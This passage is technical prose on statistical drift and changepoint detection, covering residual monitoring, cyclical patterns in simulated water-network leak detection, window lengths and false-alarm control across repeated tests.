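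Monitoring residuals can hide a lasting change. If the mean rises by 1, the first residual also rises by 1. After that, the prediction rises by 0.9 because the previous reading is higher too, so the residuals rise by only 0.1, or 0.23 of their standard deviation. Over a window of 100, their average squared distance rises by just 0.4 standard deviations, while their mean rises by 2.3, about as much as the mean of the raw readings does once its threshold allows for the correlation. A detector that monitors residuals should therefore track their mean as well as their squared size.

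*An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) builds the correlation into the test. On three network traffic datasets, this test detected more changes than one applied to residuals, with similar or shorter delays. A test that assumed independence needed a higher threshold to avoid false alarms and missed changes that the others found. But the comparison did not use a record of true changes, so some of the extra detections may be false.

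Predictions also raise the question of what should count as drift. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) points out that drift creates dependence, because an observation from the new conditions makes another one more likely. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) shows that the usual definition of drift, a change in the distribution over time, can fail when there is only one series. Its example is a process that starts at −1 or 1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random moment. Both values are equally likely at any time, so the distribution never changes, yet every series contains a jump.

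They propose checking instead for *consistency*, which means that one model, such as a trend plus a repeating pattern, describes the whole series as well as separate models describe its parts. In their tests on artificial series, none of five existing methods detected a sudden time shift in a repeating pattern. Their own method did, but the user must specify in advance which kinds of pattern are normal.

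### Daily and seasonal cycles

Suppose a reading follows a daily wave that rises and falls 3 units around its mean, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. If the reference data come only from the two hours around the daily peak, the model has a mean of about 3 and a variance of about 1. Half a day later, the average squared distance is about 37 instead of 1, although nothing unusual has happened. Collecting more data from the same two hours would not correct this, because the sample would still leave out the rest of the day.

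A reference that covers whole days has a mean of 0 and a variance of 5.5, so no time of day looks extreme. But short windows still cause false alarms, because their average squared distance is about 1.8 at the peaks and troughs and 0.2 halfway between. If the user sets 1% limits by shuffling the reference data into windows of 100, the limits are about 0.74 and 1.26, and short windows fall outside them for roughly four-fifths of the day. So the window, like the reference, has to cover a full cycle. On an artificial stream with a cycle of 500 observations, Lukats and colleagues found that settings that produced constant or poorly timed alarms often used windows of 100 or 250 observations.

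Whole-day windows delay detection, and a broad reference hides some faults. For example, a night-time reading at the normal daytime level gets an ordinary score, even though it is six standard deviations of the noise too high for that hour.

Vaquet, Hinder and Hammer (2024), in *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages*, examined such cycles in a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors and a reading every 15 minutes for 364 days. Pressure followed daily, weekly and seasonal patterns. Subtracting an average week removed the daily and weekly cycles but left the seasonal trend, and this method requires past data without leaks. Subtracting the previous week's readings handled slow changes better, but a steady leak disappears from the differences after a week because both weeks then contain it. Vaquet and colleagues wanted a method that needs no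 leak-free history, so they also compared windows of exactly one week, which cancel the daily and weekly cycles. Each window holds 672 readings per sensor, so a small leak may go unnoticed for days.

*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* by Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) explains why the exact length matters. If conditions repeat with a period equal to the window's length, a sliding window contains the same mixture of conditions at every position. A detector with a fixed reference ignores such a cycle if the reference has the same mixture. In the paper's water-network example, which compared two sliding windows, the detector flagged weekends with one-day windows and mainly the leak with one-week windows. But a detector will also miss any unwanted change that repeats with the same period.

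Reference data for a yearly cycle must span at least a year, and faults are likely to contaminate them in that time. *Challenges, Methods, Data* (2024), a survey of machine learning in water networks, describes a leak detector that uses only a small part of the history for each comparison. It applies Isolation Forest to new readings together with past readings from matching times. A self-updating model could follow the seasons without a long history, but it can also learn slow faults as normal.

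### Testing again and again

Even with a correct threshold, a detector that tests one independent window a week at a 1% false-alarm rate has a 41% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. A monitor that tests 33 independent features separately at 1% each has a 28% chance of raising at least one in a single window.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Singh used the number of features as the number of tests and reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it. Correcting for the number of features also does not account for repeating the tests every day.

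A monitor with no planned end can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving each successive window a smaller share of a fixed error budget. For example, with a total budget of 5%, the $k$-th window could have a false-alarm rate of $0.0304/k^2$. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however long the monitoring lasts, and the limit holds even if the windows are correlated, provided that each window's threshold is correct. But by the thousandth window, a two-sided test on a normally distributed statistic would need thresholds of about 5.5 standard deviations instead of 2.6, so drift that begins late has to be much larger to set off an alarm. Controlling the average time between false alarms, as QT-EWMA does, avoids this loss of sensitivity, but false alarms will eventually occur.

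Requiring no false alarms can be just as harmful. Oda raised the thresholds of several detectors that monitor a classifier's errors until none of them gave an alarm on drift-free test streams. Page–Hinkley, one of these detectors, then missed every change in the SEA streams.
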